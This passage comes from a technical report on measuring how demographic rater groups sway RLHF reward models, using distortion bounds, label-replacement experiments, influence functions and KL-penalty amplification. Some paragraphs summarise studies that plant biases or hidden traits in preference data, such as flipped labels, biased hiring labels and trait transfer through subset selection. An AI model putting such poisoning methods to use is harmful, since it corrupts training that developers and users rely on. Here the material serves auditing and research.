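The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Let k = 5, and suppose 20% of raters get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The other 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority picks the special answer 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons. A reward model will therefore score all the answers about equally, even though the special answer's average benefit is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5. The minority has a lot of influence by the standard of votes, since it ties with a group four times its size, but far too little by the standard of average benefit.

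Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If training can move the model any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 6.4 for k = 5. If the model has to stay close to its starting point, as in practice, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k. These are worst cases, and distortion on ordinary preference data may be much lower.

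### Which answers the raters compare

The exponential result arises because the choice of comparisons can let a tiny group determine which answer ranks higher. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers, for which the figures here assume k = 5. A majority of 97% gets a benefit of 0.2 from answer a, nothing from b and 1 from c. The other 3% value only b, at 1. When a and b are compared directly, 71% of choices go to a. But if nearly all comparisons are against c, b wins 3.6% of its comparisons, because the 3% strongly prefer it, while a wins 3.2%. The reward model then scores b above a, although a's average benefit is more than six times as high.

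This does no harm if the assistant can give answer c. It matters if the starting model almost never produces c and the developer keeps the assistant close to that model, because the choice is then effectively between a and b. The danger is greatest when raters compare answers that differ from those the assistant is likely to give.

Near-duplicate answers can also move influence from one group to another. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, 40% of raters rank three answers a, b, c; 30% rank them c, a, b; and 30% rank them b, c, a. Adding an exact copy of c changes the winner from a, the first group's favourite, to b, the third group's, without any rater changing their mind.

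| Answer | Average win rate with a, b and c | Average win rate after copying c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.545 | 0.514 |
| b | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| c | 0.455 | 0.470 |

Answer b beats answer c with 64% of the vote, and answer a loses to c with 45%, so each extra copy of c adds one win for b and one loss for answer a.

To test whether this could happen with written answers, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the reward model gave romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art came first. They largely prevented this change by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data,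 so two near-copies split one answer's weight. The researchers built this dataset to show the problem and did not estimate how common it is.

An audit should examine the comparisons before attributing a group's apparent influence to the mix of raters. Language models write most of the answers that raters see, and they often produce several similar ones. A group that happens to prefer an answer that beats these similar ones will seem to have more influence than its share of labels would give it.

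### Experiments with simulated minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues tested pooled training on groups whose tastes they controlled. In their smaller experiment, 80% of the labels favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short reviews. GPT-2 trained with ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

Pooling alone shouldn't have erased the minority's preference. The majority didn't care about length, so when two reviews were equally positive, its votes would have split evenly and the pooled vote for the shorter one would have been 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%. That gives the shorter review a reward lead of 0.41 points, compared with 2.20 for the more positive of two equally long reviews. The minority's preference may have disappeared because longer reviews sounded more positive, or because reinforcement learning amplified the stronger preference.

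In a larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. They varied the proportions of two groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Minority's share | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% |
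| 10:1 | 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss comes between label ratios of 1:1 and 2:1. This is because, under the pooled-vote formula, if two groups are about equally decisive, the majority's favourite answer takes the lead as soon as the majority's share of the labels passes one half. A larger share widens the lead, but accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. An agreement rate would therefore not show most of the difference in influence between a group with a third of the labels and one with a tenth.

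MaxMin-RLHF, the alternative that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, fits a separate reward model to each group instead of pooling them. It sorts raters into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refitting the models. At each step of reinforcement learning, it optimises the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. On one of three datasets, GPT-4 preferred the resulting assistant's answers over the starting model's in 57.5% of comparisons when judging for one group and 60.0% when judging for the other. For an assistant trained on pooled labels, with a 10:1 ratio between the groups, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%.

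That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because MaxMin appears to have had equal numbers of raters from each group. MaxMin's advantage over pooled training at 1:1 for the second group was 8 points on this dataset and 2 to 3 points on the others. With 50 test prompts, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) found that when the worst-off group was also small, MaxMin, which aims to serve that group, needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups' results came close to parity. A separate reward model for a group can learn only from that group's labels, and its error shrinks with the square root of their number. With 1% of the labels, the error is roughly ten times what the whole dataset would allow, so the developer may have too poor an estimate of what the group wants to serve it well.

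Their own method learns a set of shared features from everyone's labels and uses each group's labels only to estimate how much each feature matters to that group. The table shows how well the two methods satisfied the minority on two tasks, writing film reviews and answering school mathematics problems. Assistants trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the mathematics.

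| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but MaxMin did better on mathematics at 15% and 20%. The simulated groups shared some preferences, such as for short reviews or correct answers, which suits a method based on what groups have in common. MaxMin also scored lower on mathematics at 5% than at 1%. More labels should not lower the score, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs.

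A developer can avoid part of the conflict by giving different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a method for groups that may overlap, such as women and people over 60. It learns one policy such that, within each group, no fixed answer or mixture of answers would be much more popular than the policy's own. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and it still needs enough labels from small groups. It also doesn't help with questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether the assistant should refuse a certain kind of request.

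### What share a group ought to have

Comparing a group's influence with its share of the labels helps describe what training does, but it doesn't establish whether that influence is fair. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can play, and each implies a different standard for how much influence they should have.

Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. OpenAI described the InstructGPT raters in roughly this way, and preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Under *evidence*, raters help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, raters' decisions bind the developer because the raters represent the public, much as a small legislature would.

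Suppose women are half of an assistant's users but have 30% of the influence on its reward model. The table applies Coyne's roles to that finding, using his examples of suitable tasks.

| Role of the raters | Example | What a group's influence should depend on | Is 30% for women a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | How well its members reproduce the developer's judgement | Not in itself |
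| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | How accurate its members are | Not if accuracy explains it |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat these lyrics? | Its share of the community | Yes |
| Authority | Should the assistant take a side in a political controversy? | Fair representation of the public | Yes, unless a fair procedure produced it |

When raters judge facts, accuracy can require giving them unequal influence. If they err independently, the most accurate way to combine their votes is to weight each by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time then gets more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. Expertise need not mean formal qualifications. Coyne notes that people in a particular social position may be the only ones able to foresee certain harms,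 in which case a small group could deserve much more influence than its size alone would give it.

The same imbalance produces a wrong estimate of a community's views. If 20% of men and 40% of women find a lyric offensive, and the community is half women, the correct figure is 30%, but giving women 30% of the weight yields 26%. The developer could fix this by multiplying the penalty on each label by the group's intended share divided by its actual share. In the example that opened this section, B's labels would count 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times and A's 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 times. The pooled vote for the first answer would fall from 69% to 55%, which is still a majority, so equal weight doesn't guarantee a group its preferred result.

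Coyne observes that majority rule has more authority over the losers when they have other chances to be in the majority. A group that is outvoted on politics but prevails on humour is therefore in a different position from one outvoted on everything. A group's overall weight does not show which position it is in, so an audit should report results on contested items by topic. Coyne also accepts that a minority may deserve some influence even when its size would give it almost none.

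People can disagree about which role to choose. Extension keeps responsibility with the company, which Coyne sees as an advantage, but it also leaves a few employees to make decisions that affect the public. He recommends training each quality separately, using the role that suits it, and acknowledges that somebody must still decide how to weigh the qualities.

Coyne also warns of developers who describe their raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while continuing to overrule them. Measuring each group's influence offers a partial check. If a company says its raters represent the public but excludes people who often disagree with its staff, a group can lose influence before anyone counts its labels. Comparing the group's measured weight with its share of the remaining labels would not reveal this loss, so the weight should be compared with the group's share of the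 public the raters are said to represent.

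## Changing a group's labels and retraining

A group's labels may influence a reward model more or less than the group's share of the labels would predict. A researcher can measure this influence directly by changing one group's labels, retraining the model and comparing the two versions.

### Defining the counterfactual effect

Suppose groups A and B label the same training pairs. Write m(x; L_A, L_B) for the lead that the trained reward model gives the first answer in a held-out pair x, which played no part in training. The counterfactual effect of B's labels on that pair is

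E_B(x) = m(x; L_A, L_B) − m(x; L_A, L′_B),

where L′_B is a substitute set of labels for the pairs that B's raters labelled. The researcher averages both terms over several training runs, because two runs on identical labels also differ slightly. If E_B is clearly different from zero on some pairs, the model depends on B's labels.

That doesn't yet mean the labels bring the model closer to B. To find out, the researcher needs judgements from other members of both groups, and can calculate the average share of each group that prefers the model's choice. Suppose that share is 66% in B and 70% in A when the model learns from B's real labels, and 62% in B and 71% in A when it learns from the substitutes. B's real labels then raise the share by four points in B and lower it by one point in A. If using the substitutes had instead lowered the share by four points in both groups, B's labels would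 have taught the model something both groups value, such as spotting factual errors.

The size of the effect depends on the substitute labels. Replacing older raters' labels with labels from people in their twenties will probably change a model more than using labels from people in their fifties. The counterfactual effect measures what a group's labels add to everyone else's, so it can be zero even when the model reflects group B's views, because the model might learn the same views from group A's labels.

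### Removing, reversing and replacing labels

To illustrate the main options, suppose the pair of answers from the previous section has 100 labels. A gave 70 of them, including 63 for the first answer, and B gave the other 30, including 6 for the first answer. The first answer then has 69 votes and, as before, a lead of 0.80.

| Change | Vote for the first answer | Its lead | Change in lead | What else the change affects |
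|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove B's labels | 63 of 70 | 2.20 | +1.40 | The model has less data |
| Train on B's labels alone | 6 of 30 | −1.39 | −2.19 | The model has far less data and none from A |
| Reverse B's labels | 87 of 100 | 1.90 | +1.10 | The new labels may match nobody's views |
| Replace B's labels with A's | 90 of 100 | 2.20 | +1.40 | The result depends on A's views as well as B's |
| Halve B's share to 15% | 79.5% | 1.36 | +0.56 | A's share rises to 85% |

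Removing a group's labels also shrinks the dataset. The smaller size doesn't change the best-fitting lead for a single pair, which depends only on percentages, but it does affect how a neural network trains. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, the model gets fewer updates, and if the number of updates stays the same, it sees each remaining label more often. As a control, the researcher can remove the same number of labels from randomly chosen raters.

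In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on PRISM in two ways meant to reflect the US population. The first used only the preferences of 145 raters, drawn by lottery to match the population on seven attributes. The second kept all the raters and weighted each by their chance of being drawn. Models trained on the 145 raters best followed a set of principles from a representative panel of Americans. The weighted models came second, ahead of those given ordinary training on all of PRISM.

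Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so the panel's advantage over the weighted version can't come from better demographic balance. It must come from the particular panel they drew or from training on a much smaller dataset. A model trained only on PRISM's representative American sample, also a smaller dataset, did better than the weighted version too. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train on several panels from the lottery and on equally small random samples.

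Training on one group alone measures what a model can learn from that group's labels, which may differ from what they contribute to a mixed dataset. In the table, training on B alone changes the lead by −2.19, but this is the effect of removing A. *PAFO* (2026) uses a variant that trains a reward model on everyone's data and then further on a minority's. The second stage both adds training and changes whose labels are used, so a fair comparison would train another copy of the first-stage model equally long on the majority's data.

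Reversing a group's labels keeps the dataset the same size, but on pairs where the groups agree, it creates a disagreement that doesn't exist. A researcher should therefore reverse labels only on pairs where the groups disagree. Even then, the reversed labels may not match the other group's view. In the example, reversing B's labels puts B's support for the first answer at 80%, while A's is 90%. If B were evenly split, reversal would leave its support at 50%.

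Replacing B's labels with A's for the same pairs is the cleanest option because it keeps the number of labels, the prompts and the answers the same. Both groups must have labelled every pair. The substitute labels should come from members of A whose labels are not already in the training data; otherwise the model is trained on the same people's quirks twice.

Keeping the pairs constant matters because the choice of pairs can influence a model by itself. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes instructing a language model to reply in Spanish and using it to select a subset of a preference dataset that contains no Spanish. Training on such a subset can transfer the hidden trait, in this case replying in Spanish. If two groups labelled different pairs, some of the difference between the resulting models may come from the pairs rather than the labels.

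Changing a group's share in steps shows whether the model responds in proportion. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a similar design for artificial bias. The researchers modified labels on job-applicant comparisons in graded amounts and retrained the reward models at each step. Each reward model then chose responses to 1,000 new hiring cases, each presented once with a female name and once with a male name. The researchers fine-tuned language models on the chosen responses and tested them on further hiring cases and on film recommendations. The film test can show whether a bias in one kind of label spreads to an unrelated task. With real raters, the steps would be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of B's labels, and the pooled-vote formula would give the expected result at each step.

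### A protocol for replacing labels

The following procedure measures how a reward model depends on group B.

1. Have members of A and B label the same training pairs. Also recruit a reserve panel from A, as large as B's panel, to label the pairs that B labelled.
2. Set aside test prompts and test raters from both groups. No test prompt should appear in training, and no test rater should have supplied training labels.
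3. Train the reward model on A's and B's labels with at least five random seeds. A seed determines chance details of training, such as the order in which the model sees the pairs.
4. Replace B's labels with the reserve panel's and train again with the same settings and seeds.
5. Compare the two versions on the test pairs, seed by seed. Record the change in each answer's lead and the change in each group's support for the model's choices.
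6. Run a placebo. Combine B's raters with the reserve panel, divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and repeat steps 3 to 5 with one set in the place of B and the other in the place of the reserve panel.
7. Repeat the placebo with new random divisions and compare the real effect with the whole range of placebo effects.

Test raters must be absent from the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by learning individuals' habits, as Orlikowski and colleagues' model did. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for seven countries on PRISM, using 85% of each country's participants for training and the other 15% for testing. However, PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the country models also differ in the topics they learned from.

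The test needs a placebo because replacing 30% of a model's labels will change some of its choices no matter who provides the new ones. If raters' group didn't matter, the real division into B and the reserve panel would be like any other random division, and it would produce the largest effect among 20 divisions only one time in 20. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 placebo divisions in addition to the real one. With two versions of the model per division and five seeds per version, these 20 divisions require 200 training runs, which is feasible for a small reward model but very expensive for a large assistant.

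The number of test pairs also matters. Suppose the two versions make different choices on 150 of 1,000 test pairs. B's test panel prefers the choice made by the version trained on B's labels in 95 of those pairs, and the other version's choice in 55. Training on B's labels then gives 4 points higher agreement with B, (95 − 55)/1,000, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. With 100 test pairs and the same proportions, the standard error would be nearly 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The change in leads is more sensitive, because many leads can shift before any choice changes.

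None of the four public datasets described earlier fully supports this procedure. DICES-350 comes closest to the required overlap, but 350 conversations are very few for training and testing a reward model.

### Models trained on one group at a time

*Like trainer, like bot* (2017), an early experiment, trained some toxic-comment classifiers on men's labels and others on women's, then tested both kinds on both groups' labels. This was the right way to measure the outcome, and the choice of training labels had almost no effect. The table shows the share of toxic comments that the classifiers detected.

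| Trained on | Toxic according to men | Toxic according to women |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's labels | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Training on women's labels raised detection by one point on both women's and men's test labels, so it gave no extra benefit to women. Classifiers trained on either gender's labels did about four points better on men's test labels, so an audit of either kind would have found a gender gap in agreement that was unrelated to whose labels it was trained on. The women had rated comments slightly less toxic on average, but the two kinds of classifier still relied on many of the same words and phrases. These classifiers were much simpler than today's reward models, which might pick up subtler differences.

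In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with language models. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then fine-tuned seven models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all had weakened or no safety training.

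The table gives the difference between models trained on the first group's ratings and models trained on the second group's, pooled over the seven. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of one group's training comparisons the other group could also have supplied.

| Groups | Quality | Difference | p-value | Comparisons in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals vs conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 | 20% |
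| White vs Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 | 10% |
| Women vs men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 | 60% |

The paper's summary gives these as differences of 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points. For emotional awareness, which was scored as present or absent, 0.049 means about five more responses in every hundred. The toxicity result is a difference in average score on a 0-to-1 scale. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered that score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's labels.

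GPT-4o mini supplied all these scores, and no members of the six groups judged the fine-tuned models' answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that the choice of training labels changes a model's behaviour, but not that a model trained on women's labels is closer to women's judgements than to men's, because men might also prefer its less toxic answers. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 responses. This supports the scores in general, but GPT-4o mini could still give better scores to a style that one group's labels encourage.

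The groups' average ratings don't settle the matter either. Ali and colleagues report that Black participants rated responses 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants, but this figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a higher rating were 44% greater. Even if one group's ratings are much higher on average, DPO may be unaffected, because rating every response a point higher leaves the preference pairs unchanged.

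Each participant in Ali and colleagues' study rated five responses drawn at random from a shared pool. Each response had 3.1 raters on average, too few for every group to rate it. Ali and colleagues nevertheless say that all participants saw the same set of responses, which would separate the effect of the raters from that of the topic. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings per quality, enough to cover about 32% of the responses at random, and an equal number of ratings from white participants would cover the same share. DPO compares two responses, so only about 0.32 × 0.32 = 10% of the comparisons from Black raters could also have come from the white sample. The models trained on different groups' ratings therefore learned largely from different comparisons, especially in the tests of ethnicity and politics.

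Random assignment means that neither group's responses should be systematically worse, but chance differences between two small sets can still affect the models. Using seven models doesn't remove this problem, because all seven learned from the same two sets. The p-values account for variation between models and between their answers, but not for how the result might differ with another 138 Black participants or another draw of responses.

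The ratings may also be noisier than they look. Someone who rates five of 1,761 responses will seldom rate two responses to the same prompt, so many of the comparisons probably combine different people's ratings. In those comparisons, the "better" response may just have had a more lenient rater.

The same paper gives evidence of how much the amount of data matters. When Ali and colleagues kept only one rating per response, about a third of all ratings, the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.146. This drop of 0.096 is almost three times the difference between women's and men's labels. When they kept only the responses on which all raters agreed, the reduction was 0.039, but raters disagreed on 85% of responses, so this version had very little data. It was therefore essential to equalise the number of ratings between groups.

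Scores on a general-knowledge test give a sense of the incidental differences between training runs. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 2.6 points higher after training on white raters' emotional-awareness labels than after training on Black raters' labels, while one of the WizardVicuna models scored 2.9 points lower. Neither result is obviously connected to emotional awareness. The main effects are more credible than these differences because they were consistent across the seven models. However, the experiment had no placebo condition with shuffled groups, which would have shown how often a random division of the raters produces effects of 0.035 to 0.049.

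### Neutral conversations from four countries

A group's labels might also affect a model's answers on topics that the group never rated. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, makes this more plausible. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a student model can acquire a preference for owls from the outputs of a teacher model instructed to like owls, even though those outputs have nothing to do with owls. Preference labels could in principle carry such traits too. In one set of experiments, a language model instructed to favour a certain animal judged sequences of numbers, and its choices alone shifted the behaviour of a model trained on them.

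A small, informal experiment at Stanford University tested whether human raters' opinions transfer in the same way. It used conversations from PRISM participants in the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, taking only the unguided ones, which were not meant to be about values or controversial topics. For each country, the experimenters fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, using DPO on about 600 pairs of replies. They then asked the four models questions from international opinion surveys and measured how similar each model's answers were to those of each country's population, on a scale from 0 to 1.

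No model was reliably closer to its own country's opinion. All four had a similarity of about 0.74 to American and British opinion and 0.70–0.72 to Chilean and Mexican opinion. The experimenters defined a model's own-country advantage as its similarity to its own country minus its average similarity to the other three. The table compares their results with one imaginary model whose similarities are 0.74 for the US and the UK, 0.70 for Chile and 0.71 for Mexico.

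| Country | Reported own-country advantage | Same calculation for one unchanging model |
|---|---|---|
| US | +0.022 | +0.023 |
| UK | +0.021 | +0.023 |
| Chile | −0.033 | −0.030 |
| Mexico | −0.016 | −0.017 |

The columns are almost identical, so the reported advantages would look much the same if fine-tuning had done nothing. They arise mainly because the starting model's answers were closer to American and British opinion. A better test compares different models on one country's opinions. On that test, the British-trained model was just 0.0024 closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean-trained model was. The difference was statistically significant across survey questions, but it may be due to the random seed, because there was only one training run per country.

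The experimenters found slight differences in style. On neutral prompts, the American-trained model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained model used more question marks. These were three of 22 features tested, of which about one would appear significant by chance alone. A classifier using all 22 features correctly identified which model had written a text 52.7% of the time. Always guessing the American-trained model would have been right 51.7% of the time, since that model wrote 150 of the 290 texts.

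The result is weak evidence against a large transfer of opinions. A test with a half-billion-parameter model and 600 pairs per country may be too small to detect a modest transfer. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because participants in the four countries wrote different prompts and scored different replies.

### Influence functions as a substitute for retraining

Influence functions estimate how a model would change without some of its training data, using only the model that the developer has already trained. The method imagines reducing the weight of the chosen labels very slightly, calculates how the best-fitting parameters would begin to move, and extends that movement in a straight line until the weight reaches zero. If f is the output of interest, such as an answer's lead, the predicted effect of removing group g is

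∇f · H⁻¹ · (sum of ∇ℓᵢ over all labels i from group g).

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the penalty on label i, or how quickly that penalty changes with each parameter. H is the curvature of the total penalty over the whole dataset, or how quickly the gradient of that total changes as the parameters change. ∇f converts a change in the parameters into a change in the output.

The pair with 100 labels has a single parameter, the first answer's lead. At the best fit, the first answer has a probability of 0.69. Each vote for the first answer then has a gradient of 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, and each vote for the second has a gradient of 0.69. B cast 6 votes for the first answer and 24 for the second, so its total gradient is 24 × 0.69 − 6 × 0.31 = 14.7. The curvature is 100 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 21.4. Removing B is therefore predicted to raise the lead by 14.7/21.4 = 0.69, about half the true increase of 1.40.

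The estimate is too low for two reasons. It uses the curvature of all 100 labels, although only 70 would remain. It also keeps the curvature per label at 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21, when it would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 as the vote moved to 90%. A one-step Newton estimate corrects only the first error, by using the curvature of the remaining labels.

| Labels removed | True change in lead | Influence function | One-step Newton |
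|---|---|---|---|
| One of B's votes for the second answer | +0.033 | +0.032 | +0.033 |
| All of B's labels | +1.40 | +0.69 | +0.98 |
| All of A's labels | −2.19 | −0.69 | −2.29 |

The influence function is very accurate for a single label. For whole groups, it predicts effects of the same size for A and B, although removing A actually has a much larger effect. This happens because the gradients of all the labels add up to zero at the best fit, so if two groups supply all the data, their totals must be equal and opposite. An influence function then can't show which group matters more, whatever output the researcher chooses. With three or more groups, the predicted effects can differ in size but still add up to zero. Techniques that keep the parameters small during training make this cancellation only approximate.

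Influence functions can also estimate the effect of replacing labels. If B voted like A, 27 of B's 30 votes would go to the first answer, and the predicted change would be 21/21.4 = +0.98. The true change is again +1.40. The estimate is closer than the one for removal because the number of labels stays the same.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing large groups of training examples. On each of five datasets, they retrained the model without each of 1,700 groups, which contained between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. The predicted effects were often much too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true effects. Koh and colleagues also show that neither pattern is guaranteed. The estimates may be less reliable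 for a neural reward model, which doesn't have a single best fit as their logistic regression models did.

They also used the method to compare individual crowdworkers who had written examples for a language-understanding dataset. A worker's influence was unrelated to how many examples they had contributed. This is a reason not to assume that a group's influence matches its share of the labels. The result may not carry over to raters who only choose between answers, though, because these workers also wrote the texts they labelled.

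Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test for reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They reversed some of the labels in 15,000 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset to favour either longer answers (6.6% of labels) or flattering ones (4.2%), then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on the altered data. They estimated how each label influenced the model's errors on a set of pairs free of that bias, and treated labels that increased those errors as suspect.

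The method ranked a randomly chosen altered label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. The other methods that ranked labels by a score reached about 60%. Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original, unaltered dataset. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

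This success involved individual labels with a known kind of bias and no demographic groups. In a further simulation, Min and colleagues created two labellers, one of them an expert, who gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They used influence scores calculated on the expert's pairs to help adjust the other labeller's weights, and agreement between the two labellers' choices rose by 15.8%. This is closer to comparing groups, but both labellers followed simple formulas.

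A researcher applying the method to rater groups would use B's held-out judgements as the test set and add up the influence of each group's training labels on the model's errors on that set. Repeating this with A's held-out judgements would show which labels reduce the model's errors for one group and increase them for the other. The held-out pairs should resemble the training pairs, because the success rate for length fell from 80% to 62% when Min and colleagues took their test set from another dataset.

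The main advantage of influence scores over retraining is speed. For 100,000 pairs, Min and colleagues took about 11 hours to process the gradients and then 92 seconds to calculate the scores. A researcher could therefore screen dozens of groups, or the same groups on dozens of topics, and retrain only for the cases with the largest predicted effects. When just two groups supply all the labels, the researcher should retrain even without a large predicted effect, because the two groups' predicted effects will always be about equal.

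## From reward scores to the assistant's answers

Changing a group's labels can shift a reward model's scores without changing the answers users read, but even a small shift can reverse the assistant's usual answer. The outcome depends on how strongly the developer keeps the assistant close to its starting model, and on how often that model already gave each answer.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

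The first section gave the formula for the ideal fine-tuned assistant. Dividing it for one answer by the same formula for another leaves the odds between the two:

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

In the earlier example, a pooled vote of 69% gave the first answer a lead of 0.80. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often. With β = 1, the lead multiplies the odds of the first answer by 2.2, so the assistant gives it 69% of the time, matching the vote. With β = 0.1, the lead multiplies the odds by exp(8), or about 3,000, and the assistant gives the first answer 99.97% of the time.

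The smaller value of β is the realistic one. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1 and prove that DPO has the same ideal solution. A β in this range raises the odds implied by the vote to a power between 10 and 100. The amplification is this strong only if the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, since halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

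The table shows how the assistant's answer depends on group A's share of the labels if 90% of group A and 20% of group B prefer the first answer.

| A's share of labels | Pooled vote for first answer | Assistant gives it, β = 1 | Assistant gives it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 99.9999% |
| 70% | 69% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 45% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 65% |
| 40% | 48% | 48% | 31% |
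| 30% | 41% | 41% | 3% |

With β = 0.1, nearly all of the change in the assistant's answers happens while A's share is between 30% and 60%. Cutting B's share from 30% to 15% raises the reward lead from 0.80 to 1.36 but barely affects the answers. A researcher who counted only the answers might conclude that B's labels had no influence. The logarithm of the assistant's odds is a better measure because it changes in proportion to the reward lead, even when one answer is almost certain.

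Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this distortion remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the assistant ignores the minority altogether. Stopping training early doesn't fully solve the problem, because training still moves the assistant towards the same distorted target.

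Both papers propose rewarding the assistant for spreading its probability over several answers. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on two small language models, this reduced the divergence between the assistant's answers and the preferences implied by the reward model by 29% and 41%. Slocum and colleagues use separate settings for variety and for closeness to the starting model. One choice of settings makes the assistant reproduce the vote shares, apart from a factor for the starting model, but the quality of its answers declined as the settings approached that choice. They also note that amplifying the majority can be useful. A developer would want the assistant to ignore the 31% who chose the second answer if they were careless, but if they were mostly members of group B expressing a settled view, amplifying the majority removes that view from the assistant's answers.

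### When equal rankings give equal assistants

The formula depends on how far one answer's reward score leads the other's, as well as on which answer leads. Two reward models with the same preference rankings can therefore produce different outcomes in training, though Elle argues otherwise, and an audit can't ignore the size of reward scores. Suppose two reward models prefer the same answer, the starting model gives that answer only 2% of the time, and β is 0.1. Training with a reward model that gives the answer a lead of 0.3 produces an assistant that chooses it 29% of the time. With a lead of 0.8, the assistant chooses it 98% of the time.

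Elle's claim does hold if the developer uses no penalty, because the ideal assistant then always gives the top-scoring answer. It also holds if the developer skips reinforcement learning, samples several answers from the starting model and shows the user the one with the highest score. It is nearly true whenever the leads are large compared with β and the starting model gives each answer fairly often. Large leads may be common. On pairs of answers that divided raters, the scores from Zhang and colleagues' reward model differed by 1.22 points on average. With β = 0.1, a lead of that size multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 200,000.

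The claim fails for close calls and for answers that the starting model rarely gives. An answer with starting odds of 1 to 100,000 still appears only about 3% of the time after its odds increase 3,000-fold. A group that prefers an unusual style can therefore win the vote and still see little of that style in the assistant's answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the starting model's probability is very small, which makes such answers hard to audit too.

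Elle's evidence is also about rankings of groups rather than answers. The order of groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across the seven reward models, but two reward models can both match low-income people best and still score different answers highest on many questions. Elle did not train assistants on the reward models and lists this as future work.

### Preferences that seemed not to reach the assistant

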